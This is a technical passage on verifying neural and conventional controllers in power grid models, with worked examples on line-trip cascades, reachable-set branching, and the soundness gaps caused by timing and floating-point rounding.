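One version of the analysis assumes that all three areas always have the same frequency, so the coupling terms between them disappear. This assumption is roughly true of a well-connected grid, but the guarantee depends on it. The other version treats the neighbors' frequencies as disturbances that can take any value the contracts allow. For one area, this raised the bound on the difference between the models from 0.1016 to 0.1896 hertz.

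With the larger bound, the controller must keep the simplified model's frequency closer to normal. The second version guarantees that after a loss of up to 100 MW in area 3, no area's frequency falls more than 0.6 hertz below normal. The bound for area 3, which accounts for uncertainty about the model and the neighboring areas, was 0.1992 hertz, or a third of the permitted deviation. The simplified model therefore had to stay within about 0.4 hertz to guarantee that the full model stayed within 0.6.

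These bounds are probably loose. In an earlier test on a single area with no neighbors, Wooding and colleagues computed a bound of 0.1019 hertz. The largest difference in simulation was 0.0541 hertz, so the true maximum lies between the two.

The controllers in this study weren't neural networks either. A design program computed them from a finite set of states and actions to meet the contracts, taking 78 minutes for one area. A trained neural controller already exists, so the modeler has to find a contract that it satisfies instead. A reachability tool could in principle supply one, but no published contract study of a power grid appears to have tried this.

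## What happens when the bound straddles a limit that trips equipment?

A gain matrix works as long as a small change in one component causes a limited change in the others. Line trips break this rule because a slight increase in flow past a line's limit disconnects the line and pushes all of its power onto other lines. No finite gain can describe that jump, so a cascade model needs another way to handle an envelope that includes flows on both sides of a limit.

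### Three parallel lines

Suppose three parallel lines with limits of 30, 40 and 50 MW feed a 100 MW load. A battery at the load supplies u MW and the lines share the rest equally, so each carries (100 − u)/3 MW.

If the controller's true output always lies between 12 and 20 MW, each line carries between 26.7 and 29.3 MW and none of them trips. But if a tool can only bound the output between 5 and 25 MW, each line may carry anything from 25 to 31.7 MW, which includes the limit of the 30 MW line.

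The 30 MW line trips if u is below 10 MW. The other two lines then carry between 45 and 47.5 MW each, so the 40 MW line trips too. That leaves between 90 and 95 MW for the 50 MW line, which also trips. Any output below 10 MW therefore trips all three lines, while an output of 10 MW or more trips none. A sound model has to report both outcomes, even though the real controller never causes a failure.

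The position of the error matters more than its size. An envelope from 10 to 40 MW is wider than one from 5 to 25 MW, but it proves that no line trips. If its lower end were 9.9 MW, it would no longer rule out losing all three lines.

Soltan, Mazauric and Zussman (2014), in *Cascading Failures in Power Grids – Analysis and Algorithms*, prove that a DC cascade can be this sensitive to an arbitrarily small change. They construct grids in which one line's failure causes no further failures, but would cause every line to fail if a single line's capacity were slightly lower.

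Even rounding errors can change the result. In *A Decoupled Approach for Modeling N-k Interdiction with Induced Failures*, Chio, Sundar and colleagues (2026) solved the same cascade problem in two ways that should be equivalent. The answers sometimes differed because a flow was within the solver's numerical tolerance of a line's limit. To stay sound, a model should treat any flow that close to a limit as ambiguous.

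### Following every branch

Control engineers call a system hybrid if it combines continuous motion with sudden changes, such as a switch to different equations. The condition that triggers a change is called a guard. *Hybrid dynamical systems modeling of power systems* (Odunlami, Netto and Susuki, 2025) gives the example of a generator with two parallel lines, whose protection switches to the other line when the current passes a threshold. The paper also describes a version in which one state can have several possible successors, which suits switching that is ambiguous because of protection logic or communication delays. This version also fits a trip that is ambiguous because the bound straddles the limit.

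The most accurate approach is to follow each possibility separately. In the three-line example, the model splits the envelope at 10 MW into one branch where all the lines stay in service and u is between 10 and 25 MW, and another where the 30 MW line trips and u is between 5 and 10 MW.

The model has to keep using the narrower range of u throughout its branch. If it went back to the full envelope after the trip, it would calculate a flow of 37.5 to 47.5 MW on each of the two remaining lines, and the 40 MW line might appear to survive. That line would survive only if u were at least 20 MW, and the 30 MW line would not have tripped at that output.

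This reasoning assumes that the battery holds its output. If the controller takes a new reading after the trip, it might raise the output to 20 MW and save the other two lines. The model then needs a new envelope for the states in that branch.

With m ambiguous lines, there can be up to 2ᵐ combinations of lines in and out of service, or more than a million for 20 lines. The count can be even higher in a model that follows the grid over time, because each line might trip at many different moments. Duggirala and Bak (2019) note in *Aggregation Strategies in Reachable Set Computation of Hybrid Systems* that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of such changes. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) explains that accurate tools need very small time steps, so many consecutive sets touch the guard, and each would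 start a separate calculation. With 50 such sets at each of three trips, there would be 125,000 sequences to follow.

The question of timing does not arise in a DC cascade model because lines trip only between stages. In *An Integrated Approach for Failure Mitigation & Localization in Power Systems* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2020), a line trips only if its flow is still above the limit after the grid settles.

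### Merging the branches

Most reachability tools limit the number of branches by merging some of the sets. The tool described in *JuliaReach* (2019) can do this the standard way, by enclosing several sets in their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all.

Tools usually merge sets that follow the same equations. In a cascade model, those are sets with the same lines in service, so the merged set still shows which lines have failed but not in what order. Merging can save a lot of work, because ten lines can trip one at a time in 3.6 million different orders but produce at most 1,024 combinations of failed lines.

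To produce a single set, the model must also merge different grids. One way is to let the susceptance of a doubtful line (B in the flow equation) range from zero to its normal value. In the example, if the 30 MW line is doubtful, the other two each carry between 25 and 47.5 MW. The 40 MW line then also becomes doubtful, so the 50 MW line may carry from 25 to 95 MW and might trip too.

The final set allows each line to be in or out of service independently of the others. It therefore includes eight combinations, but only two can happen. The 50 MW line, for example, can't be lost alone. A planner deciding which line to reinforce would learn very little from this set, but could see from the separate branches that the cascade always starts with the 30 MW line.

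Another approach analyzes one region of states at a time and simplifies sets only where they cross a guard. Bird, Pangborn and colleagues point out in *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) that this method may not converge if a set only partly crosses a guard. An envelope that straddles a trip limit can easily produce such sets.

Duggirala and Bak propose a compromise in which the tool merges sets at first and separates them only when the merged set appears to violate the requirement. If the requirement were that the 50 MW line never fails alone, the merged set would seem to violate it. The tool would then undo the merges and find no branch in which that line fails alone. The loss of all three lines would remain possible, because one branch leads to it.

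### Reducing the number of branches

Many of the 2ᵐ combinations are impossible, and often only a few remain. If only one battery's output is uncertain, every line flow is a linear function of u. If each ambiguous line can also exceed its limit in only one direction, it splits the envelope at one point. Twenty ambiguous lines then divide the envelope into at most 21 intervals, each with its own set of trips.

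This advantage shrinks as the number of independent batteries grows. With two batteries, 20 ambiguous lines allow at most 211 combinations in the first stage. With ten, they allow up to 616,666, more than half of all combinations. Later stages can split each of these cases again.

Bienstock and Grebla use similar dividing points to plan how much demand to cut during a cascade. Their control multiplies all demand by a common factor, and they call a factor critical if it brings some line just to its limit. All factors between two neighboring critical points trip the same lines, so the algorithm needs to examine each interval only once. A modeler could split an envelope at its critical points in the same way.

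Bird and colleagues store all the branches in one set, the hybrid zonotope. It has the usual symbols that range from −1 to 1, plus binary symbols that equal either −1 or 1, and linear constraints that connect them. With N binary symbols it can represent up to 2ᴺ convex pieces.

In one test, a system could switch between two sets of equations at each of 15 steps, which gave 32,768 possible branches. The computed set crossed the guard only once, at the third step, so only two branches contained any states, and pruning cut the 15 binary symbols to one.

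A harder test covered 12 rooms over 100 time steps, with four thermostats that switch heaters on below 22°C and off above 24°C. The exact set had 410,605 pieces. Pruning reduced its binary symbols from 1,200 to 58, and the whole calculation took 54 minutes. Bird and colleagues also tried a method that listed the pieces separately, but they stopped it after 20 hours, when it had reached step 86.

Building the unpruned set for the 12 rooms took only four seconds, but checking whether any state in the set exceeds a limit can take exponential time, because a solver has to search through the values of the binary symbols.

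*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* uses hybrid zonotopes to represent ReLUs exactly, so one set could in principle represent both a neural controller's possible outputs and the status of each line. *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (2025) extends hybrid zonotopes to nonlinear systems, which could help with AC grid models.

A tool can also drop a branch if an earlier set already contains all its states. *Reachability analysis of linear hybrid systems via block decomposition* (2019) describes this check as part of the standard algorithm. In a cascade model, the two sets must also have the same lines in service, because the same battery output can be harmless in one grid configuration and cause a trip in another.

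Ruling out the branch at the neural network may be easier still. In the three-line example, a verifier only has to prove that the output never falls below 10 MW. The true minimum is 12 MW, so the proof has 2 MW to spare, and the upper limit doesn't matter.

### A worst case inside the envelope

Once equipment can trip, the worst battery output may lie between the two ends of the envelope, so running the cascade model only at the ends can miss it. The ends are enough as long as the grid stays the same, because each line's flow is then a linear function of the battery's output and takes its extreme values at the ends.

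Suppose demand at the end of the three lines falls to 70 MW and the battery starts charging at a constant c MW, so each line carries (70 + c)/3 MW. The envelope for c runs from 10 to 40 MW. If the battery charges at more than 35 MW, a fast breaker disconnects it before any line can overheat.

| Charging power (MW) | Flow on each line (MW) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 26.7 to 30 | nothing trips |
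| above 20, up to 35 | above 30, up to 35 | all three lines trip |
| above 35, up to 40 | 23.3 after the breaker opens | only the battery disconnects |

Both ends of the envelope are safe for the lines, but half of the values in between cause a blackout. Testing the midpoint, 25 MW, would reveal the problem here, but it would miss the problem if the breaker opened at 22 MW, because the dangerous range would then run only from 20 to 22 MW. A reliable test has to find the critical points, in this case 20 and 35 MW, and check each interval between them.

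With several batteries, testing every combination of lowest and highest outputs would not be enough either, because the dangerous region may contain none of those combinations.

Bienstock and Grebla found a related effect. In a three-stage cascade on a 118-bus grid, the control served the most demand at the end by first cutting all demand to about 72 percent. A smaller cut allowed more lines to trip, while a larger one gave up demand unnecessarily. The best action was therefore between the two ends of the range of possible actions.

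Initial line failures can also have non-monotone effects. Soltan and colleagues construct a grid that loses all its demand when one line fails but none when that line fails together with others, even though the grid stays connected. A modeler therefore can't assume that the largest set of initial failures gives the worst outcome. This result concerns sets of failed lines, not a controller's output, but it rules out the same kind of shortcut.

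### Searching for the worst cascade

Several published methods search directly for the most damaging cascade. Soltan and colleagues prove that finding the worst set of initial line failures is NP-hard, so large searches generally rely on approximations or on the particular grid being easy to search.

Chio and colleagues extend N-k analysis, which looks for the k lines whose simultaneous failure would force the largest cut in demand. Their method repeats these steps:

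1. An imagined attacker chooses k lines to disable.
2. A response model works out which other lines trip before the grid's operators can react.
3. The operators adjust generation and cut as little demand as possible on the remaining grid.

The attacker then uses the result to make a better choice. For values of k from 1 to 8, accounting for the extra trips raised the worst cut in demand by an average of 60.8 percent under typical loading and 135.6 percent under heavy loading. On a 240-bus grid with k = 3, the ordinary analysis found a cut of 14.5 percent of demand, while the extended analysis replaced one of the three lines with another and found a cut of 25.1 percent. Chio and colleagues used a heuristic search, so it may have missed worse choices.

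In this search, only the initial line failures are uncertain. The response after that follows a fixed rule, in which generators in each connected part of the grid share any imbalance equally. The method's guarantees require the same initial failures to always cause the same further trips, which isn't true if a controller's output can lie anywhere in an envelope.

A modeler could restore that condition by making the response model always return the most damaging set of trips the envelope allows. But the response model would then have to run the operators' step for each candidate set to find the most damaging one. The framework gets much of its speed from keeping those two steps separate, and the version that combined them failed to solve grids of more than 300 buses within 30 minutes.

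Zhai and colleagues treat the size of an initial change to one line's admittance (its susceptance in a DC model) as the uncertain quantity in their search. Their method uses derivatives, which don't exist at a sudden trip, so they replace the jump with a steep but smooth curve. For a line with a limit of 1 unit, the curve falls from fully connected to disconnected as the flow rises from about 0.002 percent below the limit to 0.002 percent above it. A flow inside that band leaves the line partly connected, which a real breaker would not do.

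On a 9-bus grid, the worst disturbance the search found was the complete loss of one line, which eventually cut power to every customer. On a 14-bus grid, the worst disturbance it found changed one line's admittance by only about a third but still isolated eight buses. The search restarts from random points and is certain to find the worst case only as the number of restarts goes to infinity, so the ten restarts Zhai and colleagues used may have missed a worse disturbance.

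Bienstock and Grebla instead treat the trip rule as uncertain. In their tests, a line always trips at its limit and has a 50 percent chance of tripping if its flow is within 5 percent below that limit. With an exact trip rule, the best plan for cutting demand over five stages kept 86.84 percent of demand supplied. The same plan kept only 23.07 percent under the random rule, because different lines tripped and the plan no longer suited the grid. A plan designed for the random rule kept 78.36 percent. It maximizes the average over sampled outcomes, so it doesn't guarantee a good result in the worst case.

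Even an exact bound on the controller's output can be inconclusive if the trip rule is uncertain. If the 30 MW line could trip at any flow above 28.5 MW, the battery would have to supply at least 14.5 MW to rule out a trip. The controller's true range starts at 12 MW, so the model would again have to report both no failure and the loss of all three lines as possible outcomes.

None of these searches treats a controller's output as the uncertain quantity. A mixed-integer program could do so by adding one yes-or-no variable z for each ambiguous line. If f is the line's flow, F its limit and M a number larger than any possible gap between them, the constraints are

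f − F ≤ Mz and F − f ≤ M(1 − z).

If z = 0, the line stays in service and f cannot exceed F; if z = 1, the line trips and f cannot be below F. Flows in the opposite direction need a similar pair of constraints. At exactly f = F, the program allows both outcomes, as a sound model should. The solver would look for the outputs within the envelope that lead to the worst result.

The exact encoding of a ReLU network uses the same type of program, so for a small controller the modeler could include the network instead of the envelope. In the original three-line example, the solver would then find no output below 12 MW and could prove that nothing trips. However, in the worst case, the solving time could double with every unstable neuron and every ambiguous line. No published cascade study appears to have tried either version.

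## What has been tried on electric power systems?

Researchers have tried most parts of this method on power grid models, but usually one at a time. Some have bounded a neural network without modeling how the grid responds. Others have computed reachable sets of grids whose controllers follow simple formulas. Far fewer have included both a neural controller and grid dynamics in the same calculation.

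### Networks that choose generator settings

Grid operators regularly solve the AC optimal power flow problem to find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand and keep voltages, line flows and generator outputs within limits. The AC equations make the problem slow to solve, so researchers train neural networks to predict the solution from the demand at each bus. A network that is accurate on average can still predict settings that would overload a line under some unusual pattern of demand.

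*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) bounded the worst violation of each limit on test grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. Each load could take any value between 60 and 100 percent of its nominal level. The largest grid has 503 loads, and the active and reactive power of each are inputs to the neural network, which gives it about 1,000 inputs, compared with at most 12 for any controller in the ARCH competition.

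Researchers compared two neural network designs. The "power" network predicts the power and voltage of each generator, and an ordinary power-flow solver then computes the state of the rest of the grid. The "voltage" network predicts the voltage at every bus, and a fixed formula then gives the line flows.

Giraud and colleagues could bound line flows only for the voltage network. The power-flow solver repeats a calculation until it converges, so it has no fixed formula that CROWN can pass bounds through. A battery controller presents the same difficulty as the power network, because it sets an injection and the rest of the grid adjusts. The difficulty disappears in a DC model, where flows are linear functions of the injections. In an AC model, the analysis must also bound the power-flow solution. Giraud and colleagues leave that to future work, and the affine arithmetic of Vaccaro and colleagues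 is one candidate method.

The verifier, α,β-CROWN, checks yes-or-no claims, such as whether a violation always stays below a given threshold. To find the worst violation, Giraud and colleagues tested a threshold halfway between the known lower and upper limits, then lowered it after a proof and raised it after a counterexample or a timeout. The reported upper limit drops only after a proof, so it is sound even if time runs out.

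They trained each network twice, once normally and once with a penalty on the worst-case violations that CROWN computes. The table shows the largest voltage violation for the voltage networks, in multiples of the nominal voltage. "Sampled" is the largest violation in 5,000 test cases, and "proved" is the upper limit from α,β-CROWN.

| Buses | Ordinary, sampled | Ordinary, proved | With penalty, sampled | With penalty, proved |
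|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The true worst case lies between the sampled and proved figures. For the ordinary 793-bus network, that range is 0.01 to 53, which is too wide to be useful. The penalty narrowed it to between 0.05 and 0.35 while keeping the network's generator costs close to optimal. The upper figure is still large, since grids typically allow voltages to deviate by only about 0.06. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that it may have to fall further before widespread use.

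Their result on line flows is more directly relevant to cascades. On the 57-bus grid, they proved that the flows computed from the network's voltages never exceed a line's limit for any demand within the region. On the larger grids, the penalty cut the proved violation by a factor of at least seven but did not eliminate it.

This proof has a gap because the predicted voltages don't exactly reproduce the demand that the network was given. The implied active power at individual loads matched the real demand to 98.4 percent on average on the 57-bus grid, but only to 84.9 percent on the 793-bus grid. A real grid has to serve the real demand, so its flows would differ from those in the proof.

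Very short lines make the problem worse. Giraud and colleagues give the example of a line so short that a 1 percent voltage error becomes a current error of about 50 times the base value. A DC model would have the same problem if a tool bounded the voltage angles at the two ends separately and then subtracted them. Computing the flows directly from bounded injections avoids this.

Giraud and colleagues also tried narrowing the range of demand toward a single point. Nearly all the proved violations vanished for the power networks, but large ones remained for the voltage networks. They attribute these mainly to the nonlinear formulas that the verifier has to relax. Splitting the region into pieces would therefore probably help much more with a network that outputs generator settings directly.

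All these results apply to the power system at a single moment, so the proofs don't cover whether a generator can move from one setting to the next in the time available. Giraud and colleagues list this as future work.

An older approach encodes the network exactly, as a mixed-integer program. Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022) point out in *Closing the Loop* that this form lets engineers insert a ReLU network into any optimization or control problem. Their own network estimates how close a planned North Sea wind power hub is to instability but doesn't control anything. The "loop" in the title refers to using test results to retrain the network. Giraud and colleagues consider exact encodings practical only for moderately sized networks with linear constraints. A small battery controller in a DC cascade model would meet both conditions.

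### A grid defender and its frequency band

Maiti and Dey (2024), in *Smart Grid Security*, used reinforcement learning to train a neural network "defender" that protects a grid from cyberattacks by shedding load, reducing generation and disconnecting lines. These actions could directly affect a cascade. Its inputs include generator frequencies, line flows and signals from anomaly detectors. The test grids had 14, 37 and 39 buses.

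After training, Maiti and Dey used NNV to compute the network's range of outputs over a set of readings that included frequencies up to 80 Hz, which took 20 minutes. The training goal was to keep the grid between 59.5 and 60.5 Hz, but the check could produce counterexamples for that band. They then widened the band to 58–62 Hz, outside which customers' equipment suffers damage, and the network passed the check.

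The choice of frequency band matters in a cascade model because much of the automatic protection acts between 58 and 62 Hz. In Maiti and Dey's grid models, conventional protection sheds 5 percent of the load at 59.3 Hz and 25 percent at 58.3 Hz, and it trips generators immediately at 61.8 Hz. A guarantee that frequency stays within 58–62 Hz allows all of these actions, but a guarantee of 59.5–60.5 Hz would have ruled them out.

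It is also unclear what the check proved. The network outputs actions, such as how much load to shed, and Maiti and Dey don't explain how they turn an action into a frequency. The frequency depends on how the grid responds, but the verification doesn't model the grid. It covers only one decision, not the readings that follow, so it can't show that the grid stays between 58 and 62 Hz.

The evidence on the grid's behavior comes from simulation. In the attacks that Maiti and Dey plotted, the defender kept the average generator frequency within 0.5 Hz of normal, while under conventional protection it left the 58–62 Hz band. With five lines out of service and four transformers short-circuited on the 39-bus grid, the defender did about as well as conventional protection. When the line data contained large errors, the frequency deviated from normal by more than 0.5 Hz but less than 2 Hz.

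A cascade modeler could still use the kind of set that NNV computes by treating it as a set of actions. For example, if the set showed that the defender sheds between 5 and 15 percent of the load anywhere in a region, the modeler could use that range directly in the flow calculation.

### Reachable sets of whole grids

A larger body of work tracks the grid's dynamics without neural networks. The compositional methods in it began with Matthias Althoff, who in 2014 published a method for analyzing power systems with reachable sets.

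Compositional methods exist because the standard calculation scales badly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) explain in *Review on Set-Theoretic Methods for Safety Verification and Control of Power System* that its computing time grows with the fifth power of the number of state variables. At that rate, going from the 12 state variables of the largest ARCH plants to the 108 or more of the 118-bus grid would multiply the time by about 59,000. The review puts the practical limit for Hamilton-Jacobi methods at about four variables.

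The review describes two ways to divide the computation. One linearizes the model of the full grid, then bounds the linearization error part by part. The other splits the grid into subsystems and computes a reachable set for each. Splitting saves more computation on large grids, but it can discard links between subsystems, and the error then grows according to the gain matrix.

### Six seconds on the 39-bus grid

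Ajeyemi, Colot and colleagues (2026) present a much faster method for linear grid models in *Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation*. They tested it on a version of the 39-bus grid with five conventional generators and five inverters, the electronic devices that connect batteries and solar panels to the grid.

A Jordan transformation is a change of variables that separates a linear system into independent modes. Some modes decay without oscillating, and the method bounds them with intervals. In an oscillating mode, a pair of variables spirals toward a center, and the method encloses the pair in a disc.

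A disc looks the same after any rotation, so it avoids the wrapping effect as long as the calculation stays in the transformed variables. The disc enclosing the rotating square in the earlier example keeps a constant diameter of 1.41 times the side of the square.

The radius of the disc at time t is at most

e^(αt) r₀ + r_d (1 − e^(αt))/(−α),

where r₀ is the initial radius, r_d the greatest strength of the disturbance and α the mode's rate of growth, which is negative if the oscillation dies out. As in the earlier formula for the width of an interval, the first term fades. The second settles at r_d/|α|, so weakly damped oscillations have the largest discs.

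If the disturbance is a sudden change of unknown size that then stays constant, the method can give a tighter bound, because the grid settles toward a new equilibrium and the disturbance adds no further uncertainty. Ajeyemi and colleagues use this to compute a second bound, then take its intersection with the first.

In one test, demand jumped by 180 to 220 MW at one bus and by 135 to 165 MW at another. The method took 0.096 seconds to compute bounds on the resulting motion over a 6-second period, while thirty detailed simulations of the same event took 384 seconds. In a second test, two disturbances occurred 0.75 seconds apart.

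The guarantee covers only the simplified linear model, which uses the DC approximation. The detailed simulations mostly stayed inside the computed bounds, but at one inverter the frequency went outside them for about 0.1 seconds just after the disturbance. Ajeyemi and colleagues attribute this to fast electronics that the simplified model omits. An excursion this short would probably matter only in a model with fast relays.

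None of the controllers in this study is neural, but one of them has a very convenient form. The inverter at that bus delivers its scheduled power minus K times the frequency deviation. A neural battery controller with an affine bound, such as the −0.5x ± 0.03 of the frequency example, would fit the same equation. The slope would go into the linear model, and the ±0.03 would join the uncertain disturbances. Two conditions would apply:

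- The computed states have to stay in the region where the affine bound holds, and the sample-and-hold delay needs its own error term.
- The controller's error can change from moment to moment, so the tighter bound for constant disturbances would no longer be valid.

Each set of lines in service would need its own transformation, but computing them looks practical. At a tenth of a second each, the transformations for 1,000 grid configurations would take under two minutes.

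### Reachability margins

In *Beyond Binary Controllability*, Alalem Albustami, Taha and Kazma (2026) test whether the available controls are strong enough to bring a grid to a target state within 10 seconds. Their reachability margin is zero if the target is reachable, and otherwise minus the distance from the target to the nearest reachable state. In a made-up case with one variable, if the controls can raise the frequency by at most 0.3 Hz and the target requires a rise of 0.5 Hz, the margin is −0.2.

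The method can compute how far the controls could push any weighted combination of frequencies, voltages and other variables. It then searches for the combination in which the target exceeds that limit by the most. This avoids building the reachable set.

Alalem Albustami and colleagues tested the method on linearized models of grids with 9, 39, 57 and 200 buses. The largest model has 694 variables and 98 control inputs, and the most accurate version of the method had average times of about 2 to 18 seconds on it. CORA took 13 seconds on the 9-bus grid and gave nearly the same margin, but it failed on the 39-bus and 200-bus grids. Its set for the 9-bus grid already had between 6,865 and 34,057 generating vectors. CORA's performance depends strongly on its settings, so different ones might have helped.

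Margins became more negative as demand and the share of renewable power rose, partly because Alalem Albustami and colleagues set the control limits to shrink as the grid became more stressed.

The controls in this calculation can take any values within their limits, so its reachable set is the one a box bound on the controllers would give. It contains every state that the linearized grid could reach under any controller with those limits, neural or not. A modeler could replace the physical limits with the narrower ones from a behavior envelope. To bound the flow on one line, the modeler would only need to choose the combination of variables that equals that flow and compute how far the controls can push it. As published, the method covers only the end of the 10 seconds, so a cascade modeler would have to repeat it for earlier times to catch a line that trips three seconds in. It also evaluates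 an integral numerically without bounding the error, so its results are not strictly sound.

### A neural network as part of the plant

*Neuro-Reachability of Networked Microgrids* (Zhou and Zhang, 2021) combines grid dynamics with a neural network, but the network is a learned model of part of the grid, and the controllers are conventional. The grid consists of four connected microgrids, which are small local grids with their own power sources. Zhou and Zhang assume that the equations are known for three of the microgrids and that only measurements are available for the fourth.

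They proceed in four steps:

1. They train a network on recorded motion. It takes the current state and outputs how fast the unknown microgrid's currents and control signals are changing.
2. They join the network to the physical equations of the other three microgrids.
3. They linearize the combined model around its current state, move a set of states forward with the linear equations, and add a bound on the linearization error.
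4. They widen the result to allow for mistakes in the learned model. A linear program picks the smallest error interval for which the computed sets contain the recorded trajectories.

The last step makes the sets consistent with the recordings, but a motion unlike any recorded one could still leave the sets. The resulting bound is sound for the learned model with that error interval, but may not be for the real microgrid.

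The tests were still encouraging. When the output of each power source was uncertain by 20 percent, the computed sets tightly enclosed those from the true equations. Although the network was trained only on small fluctuations, it also accurately tracked the system's motion during short circuits and disconnections. A more elaborate control scheme narrowed the sets, as did replacing one power source with an energy storage unit.

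When a vendor supplies equipment without its equations, a modeler could train a neural network on measurements to model the equipment, then add a bounded neural controller to operate it. The calculation would then contain two networks, and only the controller's bound would be free of assumptions about the data.

The power network in *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* is the closest precedent for neural controllers in a loop with grid dynamics, because the contract studies on the DC microgrid and the 39-bus grid used conventional controllers.

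### Buildings

People are also trying learned controllers in building heating and cooling systems. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) sorts the proposals by where the learned component fits in the control system. It can replace the controller that moves valves and dampers, adjust that controller's settings, choose the target temperatures, or work alongside a controller that uses a model to plan ahead.

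What an envelope has to bound depends on where the network attaches to the control system. If the network replaces the controller directly, the envelope bounds the position of a valve. If the network chooses target temperatures, the envelope bounds those temperatures, and the modeler still has to work out how the ordinary controller responds to them. If the network adjusts the controller's settings, it might choose a gain between 2 and 3, which the controller multiplies by the temperature error. The controller's output is then uncertain when the room is far from its target and exactly zero when the room is on target, so a box bound would describe it poorly.

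Buildings should be easier than grids in some ways. Temperatures change slowly, and several minutes can pass between control actions. With one action every five minutes, 12 control steps cover an hour, compared with 900 for a battery controller that acts every four seconds. Heat also flows only from warm places to cold ones, so a warmer room never cools its neighbors. The gain matrix ignores the signs of couplings, but here there are no opposite signs to lose. (A shared air supply could change this, because air sent to one room is not available to another.)

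The heating systems that Le Coënt and colleagues and Bird and colleagues analyzed, both with conventional controls, could serve as starting points.

### From a bounded controller to a cascade estimate

The table lists the links that a cascade study would need and the closest demonstration of each.

| Link | Closest demonstration | Still to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding a network over a wide range of grid states | Giraud and colleagues: up to 793 buses, about 1,000 inputs | Tight limits on the larger grids |
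| Turning bounded injections into line flows | Tio and colleagues: DC model with 118 buses | The same with a neural controller's envelope |
| Following a grid's motion after a disturbance | Ajeyemi and colleagues: 39 buses, 6 seconds | Neural controllers and line trips |
| Neural controllers and grid dynamics in one calculation | The 2023 work on multi-agent systems: a power network | A connection to a cascade model |
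| Following sets through changes in the equations | Bird and colleagues: 12 heated rooms, 100 steps | A grid whose lines trip |
| Using the controller's bound in a cascade model | Apparently none | The whole step |

These demonstrations don't yet fit together because they use different models. Giraud and colleagues use AC snapshots, Ajeyemi and colleagues use a linear model of motion, and a DC cascade model doesn't represent motion between trips. Adding a controller's affine bound to the linear programs of Tio and colleagues is probably the shortest route to a complete example. The result would cover flows up to the first possible trip, after which the model would have to branch.

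## Does the bound hold for the controller in service?

Whether a cascade study uses simple boxes or a chain of reachable sets, its guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the controller and plant. It covers a real battery only if several assumptions hold:

- The controller takes readings and updates its output at the times the analysis assumes.
- The installed hardware computes the same function as the network the tool analyzed.
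- The verification software has no bug that affects the result.
- The plant and the sensors stay within the error limits in the analysis.
- The output depends only on the inputs in the analysis, and not on a memory of earlier readings, for example.

### Timing

In the 2026 ARCH competition, different tools reached opposite verdicts on the same network. In the single-pendulum benchmark, a controller pushes a tilted pendulum back toward upright. The angle starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians and must stay between 0 and 1 from half a second until the run ends at one second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that it does. Sasaki and colleagues report that immrax found a violation in a simulation from the upper corner of the starting set, where the angle is still outside the required range at half a second.

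The verdicts don't contradict each other, because the tools analyzed different loops. The first three tools used sample-and-hold control with a new reading every 0.05 seconds, while immrax treated the controller as acting continuously. When the pendulum starts to swing back, a continuous controller reduces its push at once. A sampled controller keeps pushing at the old strength until the next reading, which probably brings the pendulum below 1 radian slightly sooner.

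The frequency example shows the same effect. With x⁺ = 0.9x + u and u = −0.5x, a deviation of 1 falls to 0.4 in one control period. If the battery adjusted its output continuously, the correction would shrink along with the deviation, which would fall only to 0.53. Only the sampled controller would meet a requirement to bring the deviation below 0.5 within one period.

With a stronger controller, the continuous model can dangerously underestimate the deviation. If u = −2x, continuous control would cut a deviation of 1 to 0.11 in one period, but sampled control takes it to −1.1, then to 1.21, and the swings keep growing.

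Sasaki and colleagues also say that the continuous model can change the outcome for attitude control, a benchmark about turning a rigid body. Their report is inconsistent about this benchmark. The results table for immrax marks it as falsified, but the text describes it as verified.

Late readings cause a similar problem. If every reading arrives one period late, the loop becomes x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) − 0.5x(k−1). From a steady deviation of 1, the next three values are 0.4, −0.14 and −0.33. An analysis that ignores the delay and uses the affine bound u = −0.5x ± 0.03 would put the third value between 0.02 and 0.11. A tool can account for the delay by treating the previous reading as an extra state variable, but the modeler has to know how late the readings can be.

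### Rounding

Most proofs treat a network's weights and outputs as exact real numbers, but computers round the result of nearly every operation. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The result can also depend on the order of additions, which can vary on parallel hardware. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can correctly bound the real-number network and still fail to bound the program in service. They know of no method that is sound when the hardware varies the order of operations.

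Floating-point errors are usually tiny. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests a certifier that does its own calculations in exact arithmetic. The certifier guarantees that an image classifier gives the same label to every image within a distance ε of a given one, by checking that the top label's score for the given image leads every other score by more than Lε, where L is an upper bound on how fast the lead can shrink as the image changes.

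Murray found pairs of images that the certifier guaranteed would get the same label, but that the single-precision program labeled differently. The failed guarantees covered distances of 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 0.0004 to 0.009 in half precision. At the larger distances people use, 0.141 to 0.3, a search around ordinary test images found no failures for normally trained networks. It did find some after Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, so the size of the error depends on the network as well as the number format.

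To fix this, Murray requires a lead of more than Lε plus an allowance for rounding that must cover every image within the distance. The check takes milliseconds per image, and it lost few guarantees on all but one of the image and data sets tested. Murray proved the underlying theory with a proof-checking program, but the software that runs the check is unverified.

In a battery controller, one single-precision rounding changes a value of 20 MW by at most about 1 watt. These errors accumulate over the layers, but for an ordinary small network, widening the 9 to 21 MW envelope by 0.01 MW at each end would probably be more than enough to cover them. A strict guarantee would need a calculated allowance like Murray's.

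Rounding matters more for a controller that picks an action from a list, because rounding can change the choice when two actions have nearly equal scores. The envelope for such a controller should include every action whose score could come within rounding error of the highest.

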